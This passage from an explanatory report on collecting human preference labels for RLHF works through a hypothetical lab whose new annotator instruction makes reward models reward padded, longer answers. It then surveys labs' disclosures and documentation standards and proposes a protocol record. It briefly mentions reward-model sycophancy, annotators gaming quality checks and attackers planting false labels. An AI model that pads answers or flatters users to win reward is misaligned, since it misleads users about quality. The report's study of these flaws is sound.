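The first two rows show that with the new line, annotators agree with each other more and repeat their own choices more often. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two identical arms differ by only a point. A lab that tracked only agreement would adopt the new line.

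The third row shows the shift the lab predicted. When two answers are equally good, people now choose the longer one 60% of the time, 9 or 10 points more than in the control arms. This could explain only a small part of the rise in agreement, because two people who each choose the longer answer 60% of the time agree on 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Most of the rise must come from pairs that differ in quality, where the new line may have helped.

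The reward for accuracy has grown by half, from about 0.96 to 1.44. More decisive annotators alone could cause that increase, but they would raise the length bonus only from 0.02 or 0.03 per 100 words to about 0.04, and it has risen to 0.36. With the new line in the instructions, 400 extra words cancel out an inaccuracy, compared with nearly 4,000 under the old instructions.

The new models give padded answers a bonus, even though the padding adds no information. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so the lab might argue that the models have learned to value completeness, as intended, but the bonus for padding counts against this. Greater decisiveness doesn't explain the bonus either, because the control models penalize padding, and greater decisiveness would have made that penalty larger.

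The lab could have missed the problem if it had tested the models only on labels from the new protocol. On those labels, the new models are 77% accurate and the old models 73%, but on labels from the old protocol, the new models are 2 points less accurate than the old ones. All the models do better on labels from the new protocol, probably because those labels are less noisy.

The last two rows show that the new models pick answers that are about 80 words longer, and that outside judges prefer those picks to the first control arm's only 45% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would usually produce a figure between 47% and 53%. Judged by these preferences, the new line has made the chosen answers slightly worse.

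The lab could keep the gain in consistency by changing the line to "Prefer the answer that covers more of what the user asked, and give no credit for extra words". It could then test the new wording on new annotators, because people who have worked under the first wording may keep following it. If the change works, the padded answers should lose their bonus while the repeat rate stays near 84%.

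## What should a lab report about how it collected preferences?

Someone who downloads the hypothetical lab's labels won't know how the new instruction's wording changed its reward models unless the lab published the instructions and test results with the labels. Large labs currently publish very little of this information for the models they sell.

### What leading labs disclose now

Labs describe their training data mainly in the system cards or model cards released with a model, and in a public summary that EU law has required since August 2025. Anthropic's recent documents include the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

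Gemini has two model cards from Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and an EU summary from Google (2026). Gemma 4, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, has an EU summary from Google and a model page from NVIDIA.

| Document | What it says about labels from people |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One paragraph says that workers on data platforms select preferences, and that the platforms must meet standards on pay and wellbeing |
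| Anthropic, EU summary for Opus 5 | Training data includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning"; chats may enter training if users send feedback with the thumbs buttons |
| OpenAI, system card for GPT-6 Astra | The section on data and training doesn't mention them |
| OpenAI, EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and its vendors "create data" for many tasks, some of it with experienced professionals |
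| Google DeepMind, card for Gemini 3 Pro | Post-training data includes "human-preference data" |
| Google DeepMind, card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Google, EU summary for Gemini | Post-training data includes "human-preference data" |
| Google, EU summary for Gemma 4 | The same phrase |
| NVIDIA, page for Gemma 4 | "Training Labeling: Undisclosed" |

None of these passages gives the question annotators answered, the screen they saw, or the instructions and training they received. They also don't mention live help or protocol changes. By contrast, in 2022 OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations.

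Some models have even less documentation. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside scorecard, found a similar pattern. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, and the average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The team had rewritten many items and added companies it had never scored before, which may explain some of the drop.

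Three of the items concern data from people: where the data came from, what instructions the developer gave the workers, and how it treated them. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same project, gives Google 0 on all three. When asked for its instructions, Google replied that it follows guidelines under which workers receive "verified instructions and/or training materials", without saying what those instructions are.

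Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for instructions because the company provided no information. The researchers probably didn't overlook a published document, because Google and OpenAI submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The scores are for Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which the companies have since replaced.

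The same companies can be much more open about research datasets. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the exact prompt they used to generate varied answers for Community Alignment. They also report that 44% of the annotations include a written explanation and that at least ten people labeled each of over 2,500 sets of answers. According to Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI's CoVal release describes its participants, task steps and exclusions.

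These releases are datasets, not the data behind a particular open model, so they don't contradict Lambert's remark that no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert names as the largest recent releases of this kind, probably come closest to being an exception. The remark still seems to hold, and Gemma 4 is consistent with it.

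### What existing standards ask for

Researchers have proposed several templates for documenting annotation. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced data statements in 2018 to describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. In 2022, Mark Díaz and colleagues published CrowdWorkSheets, a list of questions about crowdsourced annotation. Survey researchers have older rules, including the code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

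| Standard | Who has to follow it | What it asks about labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Nobody, unless a publisher or employer requires it | Annotators' backgrounds and relevant training |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Nobody, with the same exception | How the team chose annotators and a platform, worded and checked its instructions, and handled disagreement |
| AAPOR code | AAPOR members | Exact questions and instructions, and anything shown earlier that could influence the answers |
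| Transparency Index | Nobody | Sources of human data, instructions, pay, location and protections |
| EU public summary | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | No specific question about labelling |
| EU technical documentation | The same providers, except for some open-source models | How they obtained and selected the data |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Labelling procedures, where relevant |

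AAPOR's rule comes closest to what a reader of preference data needs, because it treats how a question is presented as part of the result. D'Alonzo and colleagues class RLHF as partly survey research, so it would be reasonable to hold labs to a similar standard. But AAPOR can discipline only its members, and people who run annotation projects don't have to join.

The Transparency Index has an item specifically for instructions, but a company could earn the point without publishing what annotators read. Stanford CRFM explains that if a vendor manages the workers, the item covers the developer's instructions to the vendor. The vendor might shorten those instructions, translate them or add examples, and any of these changes could affect the labels. The index also counts ready-made preference data as an existing public dataset, so a developer that reuses it doesn't have to find out how someone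 else collected it.

The EU AI Act's rules are binding, but they mostly don't cover how labs collect preferences. The public summary has fields for the names of web crawlers, the dates of data collection and the use of customers' data, but none for labelling instructions. It ends with an optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A" for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic entered "Not applicable" for Opus 5. Either company could have used the box to link to a description of its protocol.

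Providers must also keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. It covers how they obtained their data and what they designed the model to optimise for. Preference labels seem relevant to both, although this part of the Act doesn't mention them. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, has a more specific documentation form that covers the methods and resources used to annotate data.

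Regulators can see this documentation, but the public generally can't. Developers of free, open-source models still have to publish the summary, but they don't have to produce the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act explicitly mentions labelling only in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbots are not automatically high-risk, so a lab could publish everything the Act requires about a general-purpose model without revealing any of its instructions to annotators.

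Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about several subjects, including training data, and they suggest considering regulation. For preference labels, a modest first step would be to add a field to the EU summary for the question and instructions annotators saw.

### A one-page protocol record

Coyne divides the design of a labelling project into four sets of decisions: who annotates, what they are told, how the team checks their labels, and how it combines them. According to Coyne, technical reports often give only some of the reasons for these choices, or none. A lab should therefore report which of Coyne's three roles its annotators are meant to play.

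The report should also include dates, because a dataset from one project may contain labels collected under several protocols. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, and teams expect to throw away more of the early data. Llama 2's data came in 14 stages. Readers can separate labels from different protocols only if each label carries the version number of its instructions.

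The invented record below covers the hypothetical lab's project after it revised its instruction to stop rewarding padding.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the labels | To apply the designers' judgment to everyday chatbot questions |
| Dates and size | 2 March to 12 April 2026; 48,000 labels from 600 people hired through one vendor |
| Prompts | From users who agreed to share them; nobody judged an answer to their own prompt |
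| Answers | Two from the same model at the same settings, placed left or right at random |
| Question | "Which answer is better for the person who asked?" |
| Answer format | Four buttons, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no tie; training used only the direction |
| Instructions, version 1 | Includes "Prefer the answer that covers more of what the user asked, and give no credit for extra words"; 24,000 labels; full text and screenshots attached |
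| Instructions, version 2 | From 23 March, adds "Treat a wrong fact as worse than a missing one", because annotators kept asking about it; 24,000 labels |
| Worked examples | Eight solved pairs, attached; the longer answer wins in six |
| Training | Ten practice pairs with feedback; pass mark of eight; 60 of 700 people failed |
| Live help | Two supervisors on chat, with a script, attached; annotators asked for help on 4% of pairs; one supervisor took all the medical questions |
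| AI help | None offered; the lab didn't check whether annotators used chatbots |
| Exclusions | 40 people who failed questions with known answers, and their 3,000 labels; the longer answer won 44% of excluded labels and 53% of those kept |
| Agreement between annotators | 77% under version 1 and 81% under version 2 |
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 83%, at least two days apart |
| Match with designers' blind choices | 79% of 300 pairs |
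| Protocol tests | With 109 people per arm, the reward for padding an answer was −0.19 under the old instructions and −0.17 under version 1; the lab didn't test version 2 |

Most of these entries record decisions the lab would have to make anyway. The entry on prompts matters because people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward sycophancy.

The record also lets readers find weaknesses that the lab might not have noticed. The lab took the incentive to pad answers out of its instructions, but the longer answer still wins in six of the eight worked examples, so annotators could infer that the lab prefers longer answers. The test of version 1 doesn't rule this out if both arms saw the same examples.

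The exclusions can have added only a slight preference for length. The people whose labels the lab removed chose longer answers less often, but there were few of them. With their labels included, the longer answer would have won about 52.5% of the time instead of 53%.

Agreement rose by four points after the lab added the sentence about wrong facts, but nobody tested whether it changed the labels in other ways. Someone who reuses the data could train separate reward models on the labels from before and after the change and compare how much they reward caution or length. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since annotators had also had three more weeks of practice by then, but it would be better than unknowingly mixing the two sets of labels.

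The entry on medical questions is also a warning that one supervisor's taste could give the reward model an odd preference about medical answers. If such a preference appears, the lab knows whose conversations to read.

### Trade secrets and security

Labs can reasonably keep some details secret. Lambert puts the price of a smaller preference-data contract at around $500,000, and a detailed guide to judging computer code, refined over several contracts, could save a competitor a lot of money. The question on the screen, the answer format and the rate of agreement are worth much less to a competitor, and a lab could publish them without revealing the guide.

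OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the standards they want their models to meet, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. If annotators are supposed to apply those standards, a competitor would probably learn little from the general part of their instructions. It may learn more from the worked examples and the rules for unusual cases.

IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index suggests that a company can be open about nearly everything the index covers and still compete. But the score is limited evidence about the labs with the most popular chatbots, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that companies with business customers were consistently more open.

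Google objected, telling the index that detailed information about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate that data. This is a sensible worry about a list of websites, since an attacker could edit a page before the crawler returns. It is less convincing for preference labels, because someone who wants to plant false labels would normally have to become an annotator, and annotators see the instructions anyway. Naming the vendor might help such a person, so the invented record leaves the name out.

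According to Lambert, the default terms of data vendors' contracts often prohibit buyers from openly releasing what they have bought, sometimes in the fine print. A lab that wants to publish its labels or the vendor's training material should negotiate permission before collection starts, while it still has some bargaining power. The contract should also require the vendor to give the lab the screens and instructions that annotators actually saw.

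A lab could partly solve this problem by publishing the short record when it releases a model and the full instructions a year later, when a competitor would gain less from them. At release it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the instructions, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited a word. Readers could then check that the lab hadn't changed the instructions in the meantime. But during that year, other teams might build on the reward model without knowing how the lab had influenced its annotators.

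Outside evaluators could see the instructions sooner, under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic already has external evaluators test versions of its models, and the Transparency Index gives a point to developers that name an independent organisation with direct access to their training data. An evaluator could also watch a labelling session to see whether supervisors keep to their script, something a written record can't show. But this access would help a small team decide whether to reuse the labels only if the evaluator could publish at least a summary.

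### Gaming and cost

Annotators could exploit some of the information in a full record. If they knew which questions had known answers, they could concentrate on those and click through the rest, and if they knew when pairs would repeat, they could write down their first choices. A lab should publish the number of these checks, how it chose them and how annotators did on them, but keep the items private until it stops using them.

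During an experiment, an annotator who reads that the lab suspects a bias towards long answers may start to favour short ones. The lab can avoid this by keeping its written prediction private until the experiment is over.

Publishing the ordinary instructions creates less risk, because annotators have already read them. Job applicants could use them to prepare for a screening test, but this may do more good than harm if the lab wants people who can apply its standard. Preparation would be a bigger problem in a survey of public opinion, where applicants might learn to give the answers they think the lab wants. Such a survey should avoid selecting people by their opinions anyway.

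A team can keep a record fairly easily during the project, but reconstructing it afterwards is harder because screens change and supervisors leave. At the invented rates used earlier, the three-arm experiment on new instructions would cost less than 2% of a $500,000 contract, or nearly 8% if the answers are long.

A university group with a few thousand dollars for annotation can't afford a full experiment, and requiring one from everyone would discourage small teams from releasing data at all. These teams could still publish the question, instructions and screenshots, and write "not tested" in the last row.
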